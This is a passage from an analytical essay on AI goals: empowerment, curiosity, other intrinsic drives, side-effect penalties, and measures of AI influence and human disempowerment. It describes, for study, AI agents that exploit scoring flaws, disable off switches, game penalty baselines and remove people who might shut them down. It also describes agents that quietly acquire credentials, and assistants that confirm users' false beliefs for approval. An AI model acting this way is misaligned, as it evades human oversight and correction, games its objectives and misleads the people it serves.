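Soft maximization works well when the score is slightly wrong everywhere, because a small difference in score has only a limited effect on which action the robot chooses. If two actions' scores differ by a tenth of a bit, which could easily be an error, a robot with β_r at 5 chooses the higher-scoring one only about 1.4 times as often.

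But a powerful search tends to find large errors in the score. The table describes a robot with a million ordinary actions that all score the same. One helpful action scores 3 bits more than the ordinary ones, and one flawed action appears to be worth 10 bits more than the ordinary ones because it exploits a mistake in the score.

| β_r | Chance of the helpful action when there is no flawed one | Chance of the flawed action when it exists |
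|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.006% | 51% |
| 5 | 3% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

No setting in the table makes the robot both useful and safe. If β_r is low enough that the robot avoids the flawed action, it almost never takes the helpful one either. The trade-off is milder for a robot with only a few actions, like the one in the grid world, so an experiment there would not reveal the problem. Designers could ease the trade-off by restricting the robot to a list of sensible actions, but then most of the safety would come from whatever produced the list.

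When β_r is low, a fast system is likely to do something disastrous by chance. If it made ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous action, it would have about a 60% chance of taking that action within 28 hours. If the action can't be undone, taking it once would do permanent harm. Raising β_r would make this accident rarer, but it would also make the system more likely to exploit flaws.

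Soft maximization also does little about the other failures. If taking over the grid scores 2 bits more than leaving it alone, a robot with β_r = 5 is about a thousand times as likely to take it over as to leave it alone. The discount factor is just as hard to choose, and a system that has learned to seek its own empowerment can still do so under soft maximization. A soft maximizer might also build a second system that maximizes fully, since that action could score very highly.

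A separate check on actions would help with rare disasters. Thorstad suggests that an AI could estimate the chance that people would judge an action morally acceptable, or at least not catastrophic, and ignore any action for which that chance is below some threshold. Heitzig's proposal to rule out risky actions first is similar. Either rule could remove the one-in-a-million action altogether, which soft maximization cannot do. But the AI would rely on its own predictions to apply the rule, so an action that looked harmless because of an error in its model would still pass the check.

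## Other intrinsic motivations proposed as goals for advanced AI

Designers could instead replace the score, which soft maximization and separate checks leave unchanged. Empowerment is one of several drives that an AI could follow without being given a task, and people have suggested others as goals for very capable systems.

These goals differ, for example, in how an AI would treat a woman who lives alone in a cottage, grows vegetables, is content and wants nobody to disturb her. An AI that maximized her empowerment would always have a reason to give her more options, however content she was, though it might do so discreetly, for instance by mending the road to the village.

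| Drive | What the AI tries to increase or keep steady | Whose state it concerns | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | How much its predictions improve | The AI's own | Experiments on exploration, only arguments about safety |
| Causal entropy | The variety of its possible future paths | The AI's own | Simulations of simple systems |
| Free energy (minimized) | The fit between its model and what it perceives | The AI's own | Work on brains and small agents, only mathematics for the link to empowerment |
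| Open-ended optionality | The variety of states in the universe | The whole universe's | Only arguments |
| Care | Relief of stress in a widening circle of beings | Other beings' | Only arguments |
| Homeostasis | Closeness to a set range | The AI's own or other beings' | Animal data and small simulations |

If a drive concerns only the AI's own state, people are part of the AI's surroundings, and their safety depends on whether they are useful to it.

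### Curiosity as a reward for learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave curiosity a formal definition. An AI stores what it has perceived as compactly as it can, and whenever it finds a pattern that shortens the record, it earns a reward:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

An AI rewarded for learning to compress its observations better gets no reward from pure noise, which has no pattern to learn, or from a world it already fully understands. Researchers have used this and related rewards to make artificial agents explore when other rewards are rare. Those experiments don't test whether a curious AI would be good for people.

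Suppose the AI's record of the woman's year takes up a million bits. Once it has learned her routine, it needs only 100,000, so it gets a one-time reward of 900,000 bits. The next year is much like the last and brings almost no reward. The AI can then ignore her, use her garden for something else, or disturb her to see what she does. People with settled habits scored low on effective empowerment, and for a similar reason they offer a curious AI little further reward.

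### Musk's version

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, is the most prominent person to propose curiosity as a safe goal. That July he said on Twitter Spaces that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", as Fortune (2023) reported. He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

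Musk has kept to the idea since. In late 2025 he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for AI, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025). In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that understanding requires existing, so an AI with that mission would want intelligence to last and spread. He argued that it would also want to see what becomes of humanity, so it would help humanity continue. Musk added that he would aim for the greatest scope and scale of consciousness. This is a further goal, since an AI could learn a great deal about a universe with very little consciousness in it.

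In an interview broadcast in October 2026, Musk said it seemed impossible for humans to keep control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and that he hoped AI would be nice to us, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, lists truth-seeking and curiosity as his most important principles for safety and compares humans under a superintelligence to chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

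In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander objected to the original plan by noting that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. He argued that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations from then on. Even if it found human flourishing interesting, it would eventually learn all it could and move on. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a web supplement to a book on AI risk, similarly argues that happy, healthy, free humans are an inefficient use of resources for producing truths.

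Musk's answer to the resource argument, as he told Patel, is that eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and would destroy the information that humanity contains. Earth's small share of the planets' mass, about 0.2%, partly supports him. But an AI that wanted information about people would not need all of them. A pollster can measure opinion to within about three percentage points by asking a thousand people, whether the country has ten million inhabitants or a billion. Musk's answer therefore gives an AI a reason to keep some humans and good records, but not to let the woman in the cottage decide how she lives.

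Patel objected that humans try to understand the universe but are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees, although they could exterminate them. When Patel asked if that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would tell it to. That may be a sensible instruction, but an AI that needs it is not protecting people out of curiosity alone. Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity, but a capable AI could create plenty of variety without humans.

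It is also hard to specify which truths the AI should seek. People care more about gossip than about the electrons in a carbon atom, although the electrons matter more to physics. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, argues that giving an AI a human sense of what is interesting is therefore as hard as giving it human values. The result might still be bad, because people find conflict more interesting than harmony. Simpler definitions are also risky. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and so empties the solar system to leave nothing it could be wrong about. He also suggests that random noise could score better than humans on some measures of complexity. Schmidhuber's formula avoids the problem of noise, but an AI that follows it could still ignore the world and generate an endless series of artificial puzzles, each just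 hard enough to learn from.

Training is also a problem. Musk told Patel that reality is the best test because nobody can fool physics, and a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Soviet and Nazi scientists also made real discoveries, so skill at finding truths does not guarantee good aims. Grok's behavior is already a small warning. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

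For these reasons Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI that was curious above all would have no reason to stop. In a video reported in The News' *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, Musk calls his view an intuition, and he told Patel that it offers only probabilities. No experiment supports the claim that greater curiosity makes an AI value people more.

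### Keeping future paths open

Physicists have proposed a drive that looks much like empowerment. In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer suggested that intelligent behavior comes from a *causal entropic force*, which pushes a system toward situations from which its future could unfold in many ways. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) gives the formula as

F = T ∇S

where S is the entropy of the paths the system could follow over a fixed horizon, ∇S points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the push. In the simplest version, which *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes, every available path is equally likely. If one door leads to four future paths and another to only one, the system goes through the first door four times in five.

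Causal entropy counts paths, whereas empowerment counts distinguishable results the agent can choose. Two equally good roads to the same village add 1 bit of path entropy but no empowerment if the agent perceives only where it ends up. Like Franzmeyer and colleagues' entropic choice, path entropy includes variety the agent doesn't control.

Simulations support the idea. In one, which Bill Hibbard describes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole upright, because an upright pole can go on to move in more ways than a fallen one. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) describes others that imitate intelligence tests involving tools. It uses the same measure to study poverty traps but calls the general claim about intelligence controversial. Populations of simulated agents that maximize path entropy also form spatial patterns without a plan.

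Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected to the mathematics. If random disturbances are equally strong everywhere and time passes in discrete steps, the possible paths are equally varied from every starting point, so the entropy has no slope and the force is zero. He argued that, for continuous time, the original description omits something needed to calculate the force. The drive therefore depends on how the modeler describes the noise, much as empowerment depends on the list of states.

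Wissner-Gross and Freer offered a theory of intelligence, not a safe goal. The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, considered causal entropy as a goal because it is defined by physical quantities, so it would remain well defined whatever a superintelligence discovered. A goal such as making human life meaningful might turn out to have no precise definition, just as an AI told to send souls to heaven might conclude that there are no souls. But Tegmark saw no reason why any physically defined goal would guarantee human survival. Humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could probably achieve it better by replacing us.

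Hibbard expects an AI that maximizes any utility function to treat competitors as a good Othello player treats an opponent, increasing its own options and reducing theirs. The woman in the cottage competes with nobody, so an AI that kept its own paths open might leave her alone until it needed her land. If designers had it maximize her path entropy instead, it could raise the score by making her life unpredictable, which she doesn't want.

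### Free energy and universal AI

Free-energy minimization comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Free energy measures how badly an agent's model of the world fits what the agent perceives. The agent can reduce it by improving the model or by acting to make the world fit the model. The best-known objection is that the agent should shut itself in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston's defenders answer that an animal has built-in expectations of food and warmth, so the room would soon surprise it.

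Such an AI would therefore treat the contented woman according to what it expects of her. If it expects her to go on gardening alone, her steady habits suit it, whereas a curious AI would have little interest in them. But if she later decided to move to the city, the AI that expected her to stay would have a reason to keep her at home.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims that free energy, empowerment and ideal reasoning are closely connected. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, updates the probability of each as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. *Self-AIXI* is a version that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

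Hayashi and Takahashi study *variational empowerment*, an approximation that replaces a hard calculation with a learned guess. Their central identity is

variational empowerment = empowerment − total gap

The gap at each step measures how far Self-AIXI's predictions of its own behavior are from the optimal behavior. As Self-AIXI learns, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises to meet empowerment. A second equation connects this to Friston's theory:

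free energy ≈ prediction error − variational empowerment

An agent that minimizes free energy also raises its variational empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideally rational agent is also a maximizer of empowerment. It would seek power both because power helps it earn rewards and because its own drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open favors power directly. If two regions offer the same short-term reward but one offers more control, an agent interested only in that reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more control. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist that pursues truth out of pure curiosity would seek power in this way. If they are right, Musk's plan would create an AI that seeks power for its own sake.

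The identity doesn't show that the agent will look for places with more control. The maximum in it is over the learned guess alone, so learning improves an estimate of the agent's empowerment without moving the agent anywhere. If an agent's empowerment over five steps is 6 bits and the gap is 0.3 bits per step, its variational empowerment is 4.5 bits. Once the agent has learned to predict itself perfectly, its variational empowerment is 6 bits, but it can do no more than before. Showing that it will look for more control requires the separate argument that control helps it earn reward, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence.

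The derivation also confuses empowerment with effective empowerment, because it uses the actions that earn the most reward rather than those that give the agent the most influence. Hayashi and Takahashi list three idealizations: the true environment is among those the agent considers, the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and it can approximate empowerment well enough. They report no experiments, and they do not recommend empowerment as a safe goal, since they think such a drive needs restraint. Their warning about curious AIs remains plausible without the identity, because an AI that wants to know more will usually need more instruments, energy and freedom from interference.

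### Variety across the whole universe

The reader of Cannell's who imagined an AI forbidding someone to live in the mountains wanted a goal that serves nobody in particular. The reader argued that somebody will build a maximizer, so it should maximize the least harmful thing, the diversity of states in the universe over all of time. Different states count for more than repeated ones, so the sequence 0123456789 is more diverse than 1010101010. The size of the difference also matters, and black is further from white than from gray.

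The proposal has a clear advantage over human empowerment, which gives wild nature no value of its own. An AI that wanted long-run variety would need to protect ecosystems, because they keep producing new forms. Some of these forms take time that can't be shortened, so the AI would also have a reason to be patient. The AI would empower other agents too, but as a less fundamental goal, with diversity taking priority when the two conflict. Cannell preferred to empower all agents outside the AI, weighted roughly by the evidence that each is an agent. The proposer thought the two ideas might be nearly equivalent.

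They differ over suffering and ordinary lives. A universe with a thousand kinds of joy and a thousand kinds of misery is more diverse than one with only the joy. If many people already live quietly in cottages, one more adds very little variety, so the AI might nudge the woman toward something new. It might also try to stop her from changing if she were the last person to live that way. Nobody has tested the proposal or given a formula for how different two states are.

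### Care and having enough

Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues suggest a drive that starts from other beings' needs. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) describes intelligence in terms of care, which it links to a being's goals and the stress it feels when things are not as they should be. Care ranges from a bacterium's response to nearby sugar to a person's worry about strangers and future generations. The paper proposes the Bodhisattva vow, the Buddhist promise to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a design principle for AI. An AI that followed the vow would have ever more beings to care about. The paper doesn't test an AI built this way.

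Care handles the case of the contented woman better than any drive discussed so far. If she is under no stress, the AI has nothing to relieve and can leave her alone for her own sake. Her contentment counts as success, whereas it would make no difference to an AI that maximized her empowerment.

An AI can close the gap between what someone wants and what she has by changing either one. If she longs to climb a mountain and can't, it could help her train or take away the longing. A drug might be quicker than either. Defenders could reply that the vow aims at awakening, which is much more than feeling calm. But that answer makes the woman less secure, because an AI that wanted everyone's concern for others to grow might try to improve a person who cares only about her garden. Like empowerment, care doesn't require anyone's consent.

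A *homeostatic* goal has a built-in notion of enough. The body keeps its temperature near 37°C, and more warmth is not always better. In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined this idea with reinforcement learning to explain findings from animal experiments. In its simplest form, the agent tries to reduce

D = Σ (current level − target level)²

summed over everything it has to keep in balance. Suppose there are two needs, each with a target of 10. If one is at 10 and the other at 0, D is 100. If both are at 5, D is 50. A surplus in one can't make up for a shortage in the other, and going over a target counts as a fault too. Roland Pihlakas and other AI safety researchers have argued for goals of this kind because they remove the incentive to push any one quantity to an extreme, and have built small simulated worlds in which to test agents on them.

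Giving an AI a limited target, such as keeping a quantity within a range, doesn't limit what it will do to secure that target. An AI with a 99% chance of staying in range each year has only about a 0.004% chance of doing so every year for a thousand years. At 99.99% a year, the chance is about 90%. An AI that cared about the whole period would therefore have a strong reason to remove threats, including people who might switch it off. This incentive weakens as the AI becomes more likely to stay in range, because there is less left to gain, whereas an empowerment score has no built-in stopping point.

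Whether the AI leaves the woman in peace then depends on whose levels it keeps in range and who sets the targets. If it regulates only its own battery and temperature, it may ignore her until it needs her electricity. If it regulates her food, warmth and health, it will bring firewood in a hard winter and otherwise stay away. But if the designers add company to the list and decide that everyone needs five conversations a week, the AI will send visitors to her cottage, however often she asks it to stop.

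## Empowerment as a limit or a measurement

An AI can also take people's control into account without trying to increase it. Its job might be something else, such as renovating a house, and its designers might use empowerment only to rule out harmful ways of doing that job or to check whether people are losing control. These uses are less ambitious, and a flawed empowerment score probably does less damage when it only blocks a few plans than when an AI tries to increase it without limit.

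### Maximizing, floors and penalties

Suppose a robot is renovating a woman's house. She has 10 bits of empowerment now, and the robot can choose among four plans.

| Plan | Value of the work | Her empowerment meanwhile | Value minus 2 points per bit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole house at once | 12 | 3 bits | −2 |
| Close the ground floor | 10 | 7 bits | 4 |
| Do one room at a time | 8 | 9 bits | 6 |
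| Build her a workshop instead | 2 | 12 bits | 2 |

A robot that considered only the work would clear the whole house, and one that maximized her empowerment would build the workshop. If the designers set a *floor* of 6 bits on her empowerment, the robot can't clear the house, so it takes the most valuable plan left and closes the ground floor. If they instead subtract a *penalty* of 2 points for every bit she loses, it does one room at a time.

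With a floor, the robot ignores a drop in empowerment from 10 bits to 6. With a penalty, every loss lowers the score, but the robot will accept any loss if the work is valuable enough. If clearing the house were worth 30 points, it would score 16 after the penalty, and the robot would choose it.

### Relative reachability

Most research on such limits concerns *side effects*, the damage an AI does to its surroundings while carrying out a task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer penalties to strict rules, which are too rigid. A rule against anything irreversible would stop a robot from breaking a vase, but also from breaking eggs for an omelette. A penalty of the right size would lead the robot to avoid the vase but still make the omelette.

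For every possible state of the world, their penalty measures how much harder it is for the agent to reach that state from the present situation than from a *baseline*, the situation used as the standard. It then averages these decreases in ease and ignores any increases. An earlier penalty measured only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so it was no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

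Relative reachability improves on this, but less than one might expect. Suppose there are three vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. Breaking one puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875. Even with a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking them all is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Empowerment would fall by 1 bit per broken vase, which seems a better measure of the damage.

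But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss substitutions. If a robot destroys a dish of sushi and leaves a vase in its place, the number of reachable states may stay the same. Relative reachability captures the loss, because the states with the sushi can no longer be reached. Like the penalty, a floor on a woman's empowerment would miss substitutions, so it would allow a robot to replace her piano with a pottery wheel.

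### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline determines which changes the AI tries to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- *The starting state.* The AI compares the world with how it was at the beginning. It then has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In a simulated restaurant, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it.
- *Inaction throughout.* The AI compares the world with how it would be if the AI had never acted. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt so that it broke, as it would have without the agent.
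- *Stepwise inaction.* The AI compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes both incentives, because the agent pays for each change once, when it makes it.

Stepwise inaction has its own weakness. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the AI incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

### Attainable utility preservation

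*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces states with goals. Designers give the agent its task and a set of other reward functions, which can be random. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could do on each of these other functions if it took the action and if it did nothing. It adds up the sizes of the differences, counting gains as well as losses, and divides by the total for doing nothing. It then subtracts λ times the result from its reward for the task.

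For example, suppose a robot could later earn 10, 6 and 4 points on three random goals if it does nothing, and 8, 9 and 4 if it pushes a crate. The differences are 2, 3 and 0. They add up to 5, which is 0.25 of the 20 points it could earn after doing nothing. Multiplying this by λ, which is 0.67 in most of the tests, gives a penalty of about 0.17 for pushing the crate.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that expects people to switch it off could gain a great deal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The tests on small grids show the difference between the two penalties.

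| Desired behavior | Attainable utility | The same, losses only | Relative reachability (original version) | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't push a crate into a corner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doesn't bump into a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaves the off switch working | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doesn't return a rescued vase to the belt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doesn't block a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

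The successful agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A model-free version disabled the off switch. Turner and colleagues used 30 random reward functions by default but found that five were enough, which supports their idea that the ability to achieve one goal is usually correlated with the ability to achieve others. They expected relative reachability to pass every test too if it used stepwise inaction and counted gains as well as losses.

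In both projects, the researchers could see whether the agent had behaved well. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that produced the best behavior. Designers can't do this when they don't know what damage to look for.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. Using only one random reward function, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system is running, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. It also allows any scoring function in place of estimates of future reward.

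### Whose options these penalties protect

Both methods protect the AI's options, not people's. Turner and colleagues want the agent to still be able to pursue the right goal after its designers correct a mistake. People benefit only when their options depend on the same things, such as an unbroken vase. If a robot locks a woman in her room and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could before, because it can unlock the door. If it gives her the only key, it may lose options and be penalized.

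Designers could use the woman's abilities in the formula instead, but they would then need a model of what she can do, as they would if they maximized her empowerment. Designers could also limit the AI's own power. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion to penalize an agent's empowerment, since an agent with more control tends to have larger side effects. They object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer describes the agent's actions.

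### Whether a floor respects preference and consent

A floor on each person's empowerment avoids many of the objections to maximizing it. If a woman has 10 bits of empowerment and her floor is 6, the AI has no reason to stop her from buying an expensive meal, retiring as a surgeon or living quietly in a cottage. It also has no reason to make her hungry for power or force a brain implant on her. Because each person has a separate floor, the AI doesn't need to add up scores, so a very powerful AI's score can't outweigh a person's.

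The objections apply again when someone chooses to go below the floor. A nun gives away her savings, a protester ties herself to a tree, and a dying patient refuses a ventilator. The outcome depends on which of two rules the designers meant. Under the weaker rule, the AI must not itself push anyone below the floor. It would refuse to transfer the nun's savings, though she could still go to the bank. But if AIs ran all the banks, their refusal would have the same effect as a ban. Under the stronger rule, the AI must keep everyone above the floor, so it would stop the nun from going to the bank and keep the patient on the ventilator.

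The obvious fix is to let people waive the floor. This seems right to me, and it makes the floor useful for identifying decisions so serious that the AI has to ask first. But the waiver protects people only if their consent is genuine, which the empowerment score doesn't measure. An AI whose plan required a waiver would have an incentive to talk people into signing it. A floor also doesn't protect the dental patient whose dentist whitened her teeth without asking, because she lost no options.

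The level of the floor is also hard to set. Six lamps with working switches give a person 6 bits, so someone locked in a room with them would meet the floor in the house example. Designers could instead set separate minimums for health, movement and company, as Nussbaum does for her capabilities, but someone would have to choose the list. Separate floors can also conflict. If a man has a dangerous infection, keeping him at home may put him below his floor, and letting him out may put his neighbors below theirs, so the AI would still need a rule for comparing people.

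### Measuring an AI's influence

An empowerment score can be useful even if no AI acts on it. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate the effective empowerment of AI agents that browse websites or use software tools. Their goals are to judge an agent's general ability without writing a test for every task, and to notice when an agent gains more access than anyone intended.

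Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, works from records of what an agent read and did. It first converts each text into a list of numbers, which is similar for texts with the same meaning even when the wording differs. It then estimates how much the agent's action helps predict a later situation. On small puzzles, where they could also calculate the true values, the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means the same order. When they told agents not to reason step by step, effective empowerment on a grid puzzle fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

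In one experiment, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could manage an online shop. The language model GPT-4o, given a short memory, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The negative figure reflects approximation error, since true mutual information can't be negative. Nobody had told the program estimating empowerment that logging in mattered, so a monitor of this kind could flag actions that nobody had thought to forbid.

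Scores for whole agents are less reliable. In three of the four kinds of website that Song and colleagues tested, agents with higher scores usually earned more reward, but in the fourth there was no relationship. One model scored too high because 40% of its recorded attempts left the test site for real websites such as Reddit. In a customer service test where every model did badly, the smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands and got many different error messages. An agent can also score too low, because effective empowerment reflects what an agent does. An agent that has acquired a password and is waiting to use it may look harmless.

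### Losses that individual scores would miss

People might also lose control without any single AI taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a major reason to serve them, even if every AI does what its owner asks. Institutions that hold back from replacing people are at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. Attempts to fix one institution can also weaken another. For example, if the state supports citizens who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it for money when it no longer needs their taxes.

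Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but have a shrinking influence on decisions, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A measure of individual empowerment would detect absolute disempowerment, but it could rise throughout relative disempowerment as people gained more goods and services to choose from. It is especially poor at detecting the loss of a vote. In the example of a million people who vote on a public lamp without seeing each other's votes, each would lose less than a millionth of a bit if the vote stopped counting, which is too small a loss for any floor on empowerment to detect.

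Penalties have a similar weakness. If a firm's AI replaces a clerk whom a rival's AI would soon have made redundant, the outcome differs little from what would have happened if the firm's AI had done nothing, so the penalty is small. Thousands of such decisions could remove people from an industry without any single decision incurring a large penalty.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring institutions directly by tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how complex laws have become. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for how well an institution serves people.

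Their forecast is also open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes several gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If a political backlash halted that progress, the loss of influence might stop too. The proposed measurements would be useful either way, since they could show whether influence was shifting.

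### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

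Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for such distortions. Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and on a test set, over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, as when the assistant confirmed a delusion. About 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users, for example, regretted sending messages the assistant had written.

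This kind of disempowerment is almost independent of channel capacity. A man who sends a breakup message that Claude wrote could have written any other message, so his channel capacity is unchanged, but he is disempowered in the study's sense if the message doesn't express his values. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values has few options but is empowered in that sense. Sharma and colleagues also don't consider it disempowering in itself to defer to an adviser or to lose a skill such as navigating by the stars. Their definition avoids several objections to counting options, but applying it requires knowing people's values, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

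The rates may not apply to other assistants, and the study could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, are from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that such analyses often answer the lab's own questions, and describes a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also did so when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted. An assistant trained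 on such ratings could learn to confirm false beliefs without its users reporting a problem.
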